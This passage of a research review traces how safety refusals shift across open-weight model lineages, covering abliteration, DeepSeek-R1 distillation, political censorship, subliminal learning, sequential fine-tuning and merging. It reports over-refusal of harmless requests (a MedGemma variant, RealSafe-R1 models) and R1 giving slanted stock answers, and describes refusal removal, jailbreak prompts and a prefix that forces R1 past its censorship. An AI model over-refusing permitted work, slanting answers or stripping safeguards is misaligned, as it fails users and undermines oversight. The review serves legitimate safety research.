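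An experiment by Nakao and Takemoto helps in judging the NICT system prompt. They added a short safety reminder to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But MedGemma 4B went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. The same safety instruction can have a small effect on one derivative and make another almost useless, so a test that always includes such an instruction may rank models differently from a test that doesn't.

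A medical fine-tune can also become less reliable without any change in its refusals. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. They gave both models cases in which the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, such as a patient who denied drinking despite laboratory signs of alcohol damage. The fine-tuned version abandoned 50.0% of its initially correct judgments, compared with 27.3% for Qwen3-8B.

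The sample is small for the researchers' conclusion that medical fine-tuning greatly worsened an existing weakness. The percentages correspond to 9 of 33 judgments and 14 of 28, and if these are treated as separate samples, chance could produce a difference of about 24 points. Their significance tests compare each model's judgments with and without the contradiction, not the two models with each other. Their findings about compression have a different problem, because they compared a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max instead of the uncompressed Qwen3-32B.

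In the NICT and medical samples, ordinary fine-tuning lowered safety scores in some public derivatives and raised them in others. Some of the losses were as large as those Qi and colleagues produced in controlled training, and some of the gains were only a greater reluctance to answer. Neither sample shows a consistent average loss, but the models are too few and their makers' methods too varied to rule one out.

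### From children to grandchildren

None of these tests follows one line of descent from an original release to a child and then to a grandchild. Lin and colleagues compare each model with its immediate parent. The NICT researchers compare each derivative with the original release and do not sort the results by the number of steps between them, so a loss in their table could have come from one maker or several.

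*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports that tendencies to refuse and comply are stable within model families across generations, but it appears to use "generations" to mean a developer's successive releases. A developer may repeat its safety training for each release, while a hobbyist who extends someone else's fine-tune usually won't, so stability across releases is no evidence of stability across successive fine-tunes.

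The compressed models come closest to a test of later generations. Many of their uncensored parents were made by altering a model that refused, so those parents' compressed copies are at least two steps from the original release. The compressed models answered 68% of the harmful requests, about as many as their parents. Together with the rise after abliteration, this suggests that refusals can disappear in one step and stay lost in the next. However, the two results come from different sets of 12 models, and copying weights at lower precision is the kind of step least likely to restore refusals.

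Lin and colleagues used ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a Mistral fine-tune, as an example of inferring a model's behavior from its uncensored parent and toxic training data. It answered 51 of the 55 requests, well above the average for uncensored fine-tunes. Without the parent's score, though, this result doesn't show whether training on toxic data made the model answer more requests.

Properly testing whether safety losses accumulate across generations would require many more families. The safety changes among the 19 NICT derivatives have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If second-generation fine-tunes varied as much around their own parents, a researcher would need nearly 60 parent-child pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 3 points. With only four or five derivatives per family, a researcher could detect a collapse in safety but would probably miss a small loss that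 grew with each generation.

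## A case study of DeepSeek-R1, its distilled models and community derivatives

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with six smaller models distilled from it. Other groups have since retrained both R1 and the smaller models, so researchers can follow refusals over more than one generation. Each distilled model also has two ancestors, because its weights came from one model and its training text came from R1.

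### Weights from Qwen or Llama, text from DeepSeek

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This intermediate model wrote about 600,000 solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, partly from the training data for DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model. It then fine-tuned V3-Base again, on the combined data, and finished R1 with more reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless replies only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

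To make the distilled models, DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on the same collection of 804,745 samples, without any reinforcement learning.

| Distilled model | Starting weights | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained |
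| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned |

The distilled models learned from solutions that an intermediate model wrote before DeepSeek began to reward harmlessness. That model was probably less cautious than the released R1. Five of the six distilled models also started from pretrained models without refusal training, so the 70B model was the only one that could lose existing refusals during distillation.

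The distilled models clearly get their reasoning ability from the R1-generated text they were trained on. The smallest one solved 83.9% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. It is harder to tell whether the distilled models' refusals come from R1 or from their base models.

### Harmful requests in English

R1 itself refuses less reliably than V3, the other chat model that DeepSeek made from V3-Base. DeepSeek tested both on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged 25.2% of R1's replies unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added prompts meant to bypass refusals, the rates rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. On DeepSeek's own service, a separate filter lowers R1's rate on the original questions to 8.5%, but the downloadable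 weights don't include the filter.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sent R1 and all six distilled models 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. R1 replied safely to 84.7% of them, while the distilled models ranged from 19.2% for the 1.5B model to 55.3% for the 70B model. In Sokhansanj's test, the one distilled R1 model also complied far more often than the other unmodified models. DeepSeek wasn't trying to remove refusals, unlike the makers of most of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues counted.

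The StrongREJECT scores somewhat understate how safe reasoning models' final answers are. The classifier also read the reasoning, so it could mark a reply unsafe if the model worked through a harmful plan and then declined. Separate scoring of the reasoning and the answer showed that 22.4% of the R1 family's replies combined harmful reasoning with a safe answer. On 250 prompts designed to get around refusals, the largest distilled model, at 70B parameters, was about as safe (67.2%) as R1 (62.8%), so R1's advantage over it was limited to plain requests.

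Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies from the distilled 70B model with those of its parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in 350 pairs. GPT-4o judged the parent safer in 45.7% of pairs and, apparently, the distilled model safer in 32.3%. The distilled model gave the safer reply in 76.6% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the pretrained model that Meta tuned to make the parent. Meta's training thus seems to have made the model safer, and DeepSeek's seems to have reversed part of that gain. The researchers used their safety classifier to select the pairs, so these percentages are not refusal rates.

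A model trained from one that refuses harmful requests may not refuse them itself. Two other developers made the reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1-32B-Flash from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the same StrongREJECT requests, QwQ replied safely to 97.1% and Sky-T1 to 51.4%. DeepSeek's 32B model, which started from the pretrained version of Qwen, did almost as well as Sky-T1, at 50.5%. The later training evidently mattered more than whether the parent model could refuse.

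Jiang and colleagues also forced the R1 models to leave their reasoning blank, which improved safety the most of the three settings they tried. They infer that the models have a strong instinct for safety, which long reasoning can override. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, however, since blank reasoning cannot contain anything harmful.

### The same models in Chinese

Tests in Chinese show a smaller change. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom used the CHiSafetyBench benchmark to compare each distilled model with an instruction-tuned Qwen or Llama model. Part of the benchmark consists of risky questions that a model should decline, and the paper's percentages imply that there are 463 of them.

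| Distilled model | Refusals, comparison model | Refusals, distilled model | Harmful replies, comparison model | Harmful replies, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 58.96% | 58.96% | 15.77% | 7.13% |
| Qwen-7B | 64.15% | 60.48% | 7.13% | 3.02% |
| Llama-8B | 60.69% | 59.40% | 3.67% | 3.02% |
| Qwen-14B | 63.93% | 59.40% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Qwen-32B | 63.71% | 62.85% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
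| Llama-70B | 52.48% | 55.08% | 6.91% | 3.46% |

On average, refusals fell from 60.65% to 59.36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Harmful replies fell from 5.58% to 3.13%, mostly because the two small mathematics models improved. In a separate multiple-choice test of whether models recognize risky content, average accuracy fell from 76.17% to 74.00%. The researchers conclude that distillation generally degrades safety, but they acknowledge that harmful replies became less common.

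They also describe the comparison models as the ones DeepSeek started from. According to DeepSeek's paper, this is true only of the 70B pair. In the other five pairs, both models descend from the same pretrained model, one through Qwen's or Meta's instruction training and the other through DeepSeek's distillation. Those rows therefore compare two ways of training a pretrained model and don't measure what distillation removed.

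In the only true parent-child pair, the distilled model gave half as many harmful replies as its parent (about 16 against 32). Jiang and colleagues found the opposite in English for the same two models. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom suggest that the distillation data, much of which is in Chinese, made up for a lack of Chinese in Llama's earlier training. The 70B model refused fewer questions involving discrimination than its parent (19.80% against 25.89%) but more of those the benchmark classes as violating values (81.20% against 72.18%).

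What counts as safe also depends partly on the country. CHiSafetyBench lists inciting separatism as a risk. An earlier study of R1 and V3, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), took its risk categories from a Chinese government standard. A model could score well on such a test by refusing political requests that are lawful elsewhere.

### Retraining the distilled models to refuse

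Other groups soon produced safer versions of the distilled models, making a second generation of derivatives from the Qwen or Llama weights. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave R1 harmful prompts and told it to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk while reasoning. They kept the 15,000 samples that contained a plain refusal and fine-tuned five distilled models on them. All five models' harm scores on unmodified StrongREJECT requests, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from between 0.25 and 0.62 to 0.00.

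The researchers also used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that a cautious model might mistake for harmful. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused outright.

| Size | Harmful prompts, before | After | Harmless prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
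| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

The 7B model now refuses nearly nine in ten harmless prompts, although the researchers call the increase in such refusals slight. Scores for mathematics and programming changed little, so those scores alone would not reveal the problem.

This experiment helps explain the weak refusals of the original distilled models. Training on 15,000 samples generated by R1 (under 2% of the size of DeepSeek's collection) was enough to teach its distilled models to refuse. DeepSeek's collection probably contained too few refusals, or too few harmful requests, to have the same effect. Refusals in this family seem to depend more on what the training text contains than on which model generated it.

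The China Unicom group similarly retrained R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. On the group's Chinese test, the distilled models' refusal rate rose from 59.36% to 66.92%, and their rate of harmful replies fell to 1.55%. The group then tested the models' reasoning but not whether they refused harmless requests.

### Political restrictions

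R1 also avoids or slants political topics that are sensitive in China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that it does so even when people run it on their own machines, without DeepSeek's filter. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o and removed any that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as harmful. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

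R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. It answered the other 97.3% with stock responses favorable to the Chinese government. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it said that Taiwan has always belonged to China. A test that counted only refusals would miss nearly all of this behavior. R1 skipped its usual reasoning both when it refused and when it gave a stock response. When the researchers made it reason by starting its thoughts with "Okay, the user is asking", it gave full answers to 97.86% of the questions.

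The restrictions were almost absent from the distilled models, which censored 0.15% to 0.30% of the same questions, or about 15 to 30 each, while V3 censored 13.4%. The researchers had chosen questions that R1 censored, so other models were bound to score lower, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the distilled models scored so low. The distilled models' starting weights made little difference. The four that began as Qwen, a Chinese model, censored 0.26% to 0.30%, and the two that began as Meta's Llama censored 0.15% and 0.25%.

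Most of the remaining cases concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, a distilled model introduced itself as "DeepSeek-R1, an AI assistant independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" and then refused to answer. It could have learned that name only from DeepSeek's training text, which included samples about the model's identity. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the text also included a few censored answers. They tested for refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed subtler slants in the distilled models' answers.

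Political restrictions are nearly absent, but distillation may still be able to transmit them. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning samples and a few censored answers about Taiwan, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

| Censored samples added | Kind of sample | Share of Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stock answers chosen at random | 82.0% |
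| 10 | Stock answers on varied topics | 84.5% |
| 10 | Refusals | 98.5% |
| 30 | Stock answers chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten samples were about 1% of the training data. The censorship also spread to political topics other than Taiwan, while scores on reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. If the effect depends on the share of samples, DeepSeek would have needed about 8,000 such answers in its collection for a comparable effect. The distilled models' low rates suggest that it included far fewer, either because it filtered them out or because it used little text on these subjects.

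### R1-1776 and the choice of new values

The US company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its restrictions. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these to retrain the model. It published the weights as R1-1776 and claims that the model gives accurate and factual answers without ideological filtering and reasons as well as R1.

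The independent test supports the claim about censorship, since R1-1776 gave no refusals or stock answers to any of the 10,030 questions. It did less well on accuracy. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those R1 gave when they forced it to reason, and asked two OpenAI models which answer in each pair was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose R1-1776's answer in 41.83% of pairs, and o3 in 37.5%. In one example, GPT-4.1 faulted R1-1776 for describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto. These verdicts may be wrong, because the judge models may also make mistakes about obscure people.

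Perplexity arguably replaced R1's values rather than removing them. The company decided which topics counted as censored and what a good answer looked like, and it named the model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. A fixed answer about Taiwan can be biased in either direction. But an answer that describes a disputed event and the evidence for it gives readers more to judge for themselves than a slogan or a refusal does, so the two sets of values may not be equally restrictive.

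The published results can't settle whether Perplexity simply moved R1 toward American models. R1-1776's answer was closer than R1's to that of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in only 30.17% of pairs, which may be evidence against such a shift. But the comparison may partly reflect style, and all the questions concerned topics that R1 had censored. A better test would include disputes in which the United States is a party and use judges from several countries. The comparison doesn't cover harmful requests either, so it can't show whether the retraining also weakened R1's ordinary refusals.

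### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The traits passed through text so far could have come from its visible content. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. In an experiment summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

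A simplified calculation suggests why the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a starting model. Suppose both start with weights θ₀ and a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η JᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

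Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step either moves the student in the teacher's direction or has no effect in that direction, even if the inputs are only numbers. When the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the calculation no longer applies.

R1's distilled models started from Qwen or Llama weights, while R1 itself descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Because the starting weights differ, subliminal learning gives little reason to expect that training on R1's solutions to mathematics problems would pass on its political restrictions. The low censorship rates fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it, because a shortage of censored answers in the training text would produce the same result. The prediction also doesn't cover content visible in the training text, as the Taiwan experiment shows.

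Hidden transfer is more plausible elsewhere in the family. DeepSeek trained R1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on text from models that also descend from V3-Base, so teacher and student shared a starting point. The same would be true if a hobbyist fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on harmless text written by an uncensored version of that model. The hobbyist could check the text, find nothing harmful, and still pass on a weaker tendency to refuse. The likelihood of this may depend on the training method. The title of the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which many hobbyists use, while DeepSeek's listed distillation settings include no adapters.

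## Experiments on successive fine-tuning and shared ancestry

When a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, the second round may add to the safety loss from the first, leave it unchanged or reverse some of it. Tests of public derivatives can't show which outcome is most common, because researchers compared each derivative with only one ancestor. Laboratory experiments are better suited to the question, since researchers can fine-tune the same model several times and test it after each round.

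### Three ways losses could develop

Safety could fall by about the same amount in each generation, or it could fall steeply at first and then level off, because a model that already answers most harmful requests has few refusals left to lose. It could also fall in some generations and rise in others, with the changes partly canceling, if some makers weaken refusals and others strengthen them. A safety score that drops from 90 to 50 over four generations fits all three patterns, so researchers would need scores from the generations in between to tell them apart. They would also need many lineages, since a single one could show any of these patterns by chance.

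Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation lowers a 100-point safety score by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If the losses are independent, their means and variances add, so after n generations the mean loss is 3n and the standard deviation is 6√n. The last column assumes a normal distribution.

| Generations | Mean loss | Spread | Lineages at least as safe as the original |
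|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 31% |
| 2 | 6 | 8.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 16% |
| 8 | 24 | 17 | 8% |

The mean loss grows faster than the spread, so a small average loss is easier to detect in lineages with more generations. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 30 parent-child pairs but only about ten four-generation lineages.

A single deliberate removal of refusals has a larger effect than all of this ordinary drift. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, abliteration raised compliance by about 56 points. Ordinary drift would cause a loss of refusals that large in only about one in 8,000 four-generation lineages. A lineage with one removal and three ordinary steps would lose about 65 points on average, regardless of when the removal happened. If one maker in twenty removed refusals, nearly a fifth of four-generation lineages would contain a removal, and removals would account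 for about half of the total loss across all lineages.

The losses may not be independent, though. A large early loss leaves less to lose later, but it could also make later losses worse. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, draw on a finding by Peng and colleagues that a safety-trained model sits in a "safety basin". Small random changes to its weights leave its refusals intact, but beyond a certain point the refusals collapse abruptly. A basin score estimates the basin's size by shifting the weights in many random directions and averaging how far the model stays from complete failure. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a selected fifth of the Dolly dataset, its compliance with harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 5.8%, but its basin score fell by 17%. The next maker to fine-tune such a model might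 therefore start closer to the point of collapse than a refusal test would suggest.

Bach and colleagues also cite work by Ji and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior. If every maker's training pulls a model in that direction, losses in different generations will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two generations, the spread after four generations would be 19 points instead of 12, although the mean would stay the same.

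### One step after safety training

How much refusal a model loses in one generation of fine-tuning depends heavily on the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The experiment stops after one task, so it can't show whether losses accumulate. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that compliance also rose steadily with more passes through the data, from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data, and more mildly on mathematics and code.

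The order of training also matters. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-2-7B on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders, for nine pairs of tasks. In every pair, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety tasks trained first and 3.8 for capability tasks trained first. Descendants of an open-weight release usually follow the order that is worse for safety, because the developer trains for safety and others later fine-tune the model for other things. The safety tasks involved recognizing toxic statements, avoiding stereotypes and responding well to criticism, so the result may not apply equally to refusals.

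Ung and colleagues offer an explanation based on curvature. Let Δ be the change that later training makes to the weights, and let H describe how sharply the error on the safety task rises as the weights move away from their values after safety training. For small changes,

increase in error ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The error rose more sharply around the weights for two of the three safety tasks than for the capability tasks. The same approximation can be extended to two makers who change the weights by Δ₁ and then Δ₂:

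increase in error ≈ ½ Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½ Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The first two terms are the damage each maker would do alone. The third term is positive if both makers push the model in similar harmful directions, so two identical changes would do four times the damage of one. It is close to zero if the changes are unrelated, in which case damage accumulates steadily, and negative if the second maker partly undoes the first one's change.

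### Three or more steps

The most informative test of longer chains is Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks with 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They trained a LoRA adapter for each task, merged it into the weights before starting the next, and tried all six task orders. After every step, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the requests and Llama with 5.8%.

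| Order of tasks | Mistral after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Llama after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
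| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Every sequence ended with a less safe model than it began with. Average compliance rose to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama, with most of the increase in the first step. Llama's compliance rose by 17.4 percentage points in the first step, 6.6 in the second and 3.8 in the third, while Mistral's rose by 12.2 and 6.5 and then fell by 2.1. The increase seems to level off, although Llama still refused many requests, so its compliance could have risen much further.

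Individual sequences were less regular. Of the 24 second and third steps, 14 raised compliance, eight lowered it and two left it unchanged. Most of the decreases could be due to chance, but two were about 15 points, and both came when code was the last task. Code was also the most damaging first task for Llama. Final results across the six task orders spanned 18 points for Mistral and more than 32 for Llama. If each task had a fixed effect regardless of what came before, all six orders would have ended at the same level, because they contain the same tasks. Repeating one order with three random seeds produced standard deviations of only 1.3 and 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain ranges this wide.

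A model that replies to a harmful request with irrelevant code may count as safe, so a fall in compliance doesn't necessarily mean that refusals returned. On 60 other harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 72% to 15% for Mistral and from 97% to 64% for Llama after the three fine-tunes, averaged over three of the orders. Some of the lost caution was unnecessary, however. Llama originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but 12.3% after the three fine-tunes.

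Safety can decline even when every round of fine-tuning covers the same subject. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado divided 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on each in turn, compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. The decline also depends on the original release. In the same six task orders, compliance for Gemma-2-9B rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

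The decline is smoother over a longer chain. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal, programming, financial and scientific data in succession. Their safety score averages the refusal rate with scores for truthfulness and lack of bias.

| After | Safety score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 91.4 | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 |
| Law | 61.5 | −16.8 |
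| Code | 43.6 | −17.9 |
| Finance | 32.7 | −10.9 |
| Science | 24.9 | −7.8 |

The losses grew over the first three steps and then shrank, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model approaching a floor. Unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, they found that order hardly mattered. All six orders of the first three subjects ended between 40.5 and 44.9, as they would if each subject had a fixed effect.

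The two studies also report conflicting results for their starting models. Guo and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct an initial score of 88.7, which would require it to refuse at least 66% of harmful requests even if it scored perfectly on truthfulness and bias. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version of Mistral gave harmful answers to 52.1% of requests from the same benchmark, so it could have refused at most 48%. Differences in the model version, the selection of requests or the classifier might explain the gap, but the smooth decline needs replication before anyone relies on its exact shape.

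Bach and colleagues trained three models on four datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Average compliance over the four stages was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. The standard deviation for Llama was 22.5 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between stages. A spread that wide suggests that compliance changed unevenly from stage to stage, though the average doesn't show whether the losses leveled off.

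These experiments show that a series of harmless fine-tunes can leave a model much less safe than the first fine-tune did, but they don't support a fixed loss of safety per generation. A model three fine-tunes after release can even be safer than one that has been fine-tuned once. Llama complied with 30.4% of harmful requests after training on code alone, but with 19.6% after training on science questions, summaries and then code.

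### Laboratory chains and lineages made by strangers

A lineage on a model hub differs from these sequences in ways that could make its losses larger or smaller. In each experiment, one team used much the same training settings at every step. Developers on a hub work separately and choose their own learning rates, prompt formats and amounts of data. One may train on conversations with the refusals removed, and the next on conversations that contain many refusals. They also merge and compress models, and none of these sequences include either step.

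The researchers continued fine-tuning from every model they had trained, however badly it performed. Outside the laboratory, a developer chooses a parent from thousands of models and may avoid one that gives broken answers or seek out one that rarely refuses. The six training orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested also reuse the same three datasets, so they are less informative than six lineages by different developers would be. Real lineages probably vary more than the laboratory ones, but these experiments don't show whether their average loss is larger.

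### Weaknesses inherited from a shared ancestor

Two models can refuse equally often and still fail on different requests. If related models tend to fail on the same requests, an attack that works on one derivative could work on many others, even if none has drifted far. Chang, Kuo and colleagues investigated where this resemblance comes from in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

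Their main comparison used three pretrained models, each with one billion parameters. The three were trained separately on the same text, with different random starting weights and a different order of data. The researchers then gave each base model the same safety training in four separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve models. All twelve share the same training data, but only models with the same base share ancestry. Any extra resemblance between models with the same base must therefore come from that base.

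Chang and colleagues sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often the model failed to refuse it. They calculated the correlation r between these rates for every pair of models. Random variation in the replies lowers r even for identical models, so they divided r by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how repeatable each model's results are. A corrected correlation of 1 means two models have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The researchers later extended the comparison to 150 models and 25 collections of pretraining text, which they call data recipes.

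| What the two models share | Twelve models, one recipe | 150 models, 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.985 (0.983–0.987) | 0.984 (0.982–0.985) |
| Pretraining text only | 0.814 (0.801–0.825) | 0.811 (0.804–0.817) |
| Neither | – | 0.779 (0.766–0.788) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. Among the twelve models, sharing a base raised the correlation by 0.171 (0.160 to 0.183). This interval is narrow because it reflects uncertainty about the thousands of prompts, not about the three base models. The three possible pairs of bases gave correlations from 0.793 to 0.833, a wider range than the interval in the table. The larger experiment is better evidence that the result is general, because siblings resembled each other more in all 25 recipes.

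Inheritance seems to depend on the trained weights themselves. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, small computational differences still led to a different model. The average correlation between descendants of the original run and descendants of the repeat was 0.844, much closer to the average for unrelated runs than to the average for siblings.

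Ancestry was a less dominant influence on how often a model failed. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate (interval 12% to 70%), the base model for 32% (16% to 59%) and the order of the safety training for 19% (11% to 37%). These estimates are much less certain. Correcting for the many refusals the classifier missed also lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. When the researchers themselves labeled replies from four models, siblings still resembled each other more, but the interval for the difference in correlation ran from 0.036 to 0.294.

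Siblings on a hub are unlikely to be this similar, because those in the experiment differed only in the order of their safety examples. Chang and colleagues did not test whether siblings that were fine-tuned differently would still resemble each other. The shared ancestor was also a pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of an instruction-tuned release's pattern of refusals its descendants inherit. A high correlation doesn't rule out drift, because one model could fail twice as often as another on every prompt and their correlation would still be 1.

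### Stability across a developer's versions

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* compares successive versions of developers' own models. On a test of hateful content, Meta's models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B complied with less than 0.12% of harmful prompts, while their refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. Alibaba's Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in any version. With so few versions per family, statistical tests did not establish that models differ less within families than between them (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

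Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't come from inherited weights, because Meta pretrained Llama 3 separately from Llama 2 and then gave it new safety training. Versions with similar refusal rates may also have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that a new pretraining run changes which jailbreaks succeed even when the data and safety training stay the same, so an attack that works on Llama 2 may not work on Llama 3.

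## Experiments on merging refusing and non-refusing models

A merge of a model that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't could behave like either parent or fall somewhere in between. Researchers have studied this by choosing the parent models and the proportions in which to merge them.

### How merging combines weights

The simplest merge is a weighted average of the parents' weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

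merged weights = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Task arithmetic starts instead from a model θ₀ that both parents descend from and adds their task vectors, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

When each λ equals the corresponding w, the two formulas give the same model. But the λs don't have to sum to 1. If both are 1, the merge contains each parent's changes at full strength, whereas an equal average halves them.

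Other common methods combine the parents' weights differently. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between two parents' weight vectors instead of a straight line, so the merged vector keeps roughly the same length as theirs. TIES discards each parent's smallest changes from the base model. If the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total. It then averages the changes that are left. DARE discards a random portion of each parent's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. People often combine it with TIES.

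A merge that weights both parents equally can still move away from the common ancestor in almost the same direction as the parent that changed more. Suppose one parent's task vector has length 4, the other's has length 1, and the two are perpendicular, meaning that the changes are unrelated. Their sum has length √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, so its cosine similarity is 4/4.12 = 0.97 to the longer vector and 1/4.12 = 0.24 to the shorter one.

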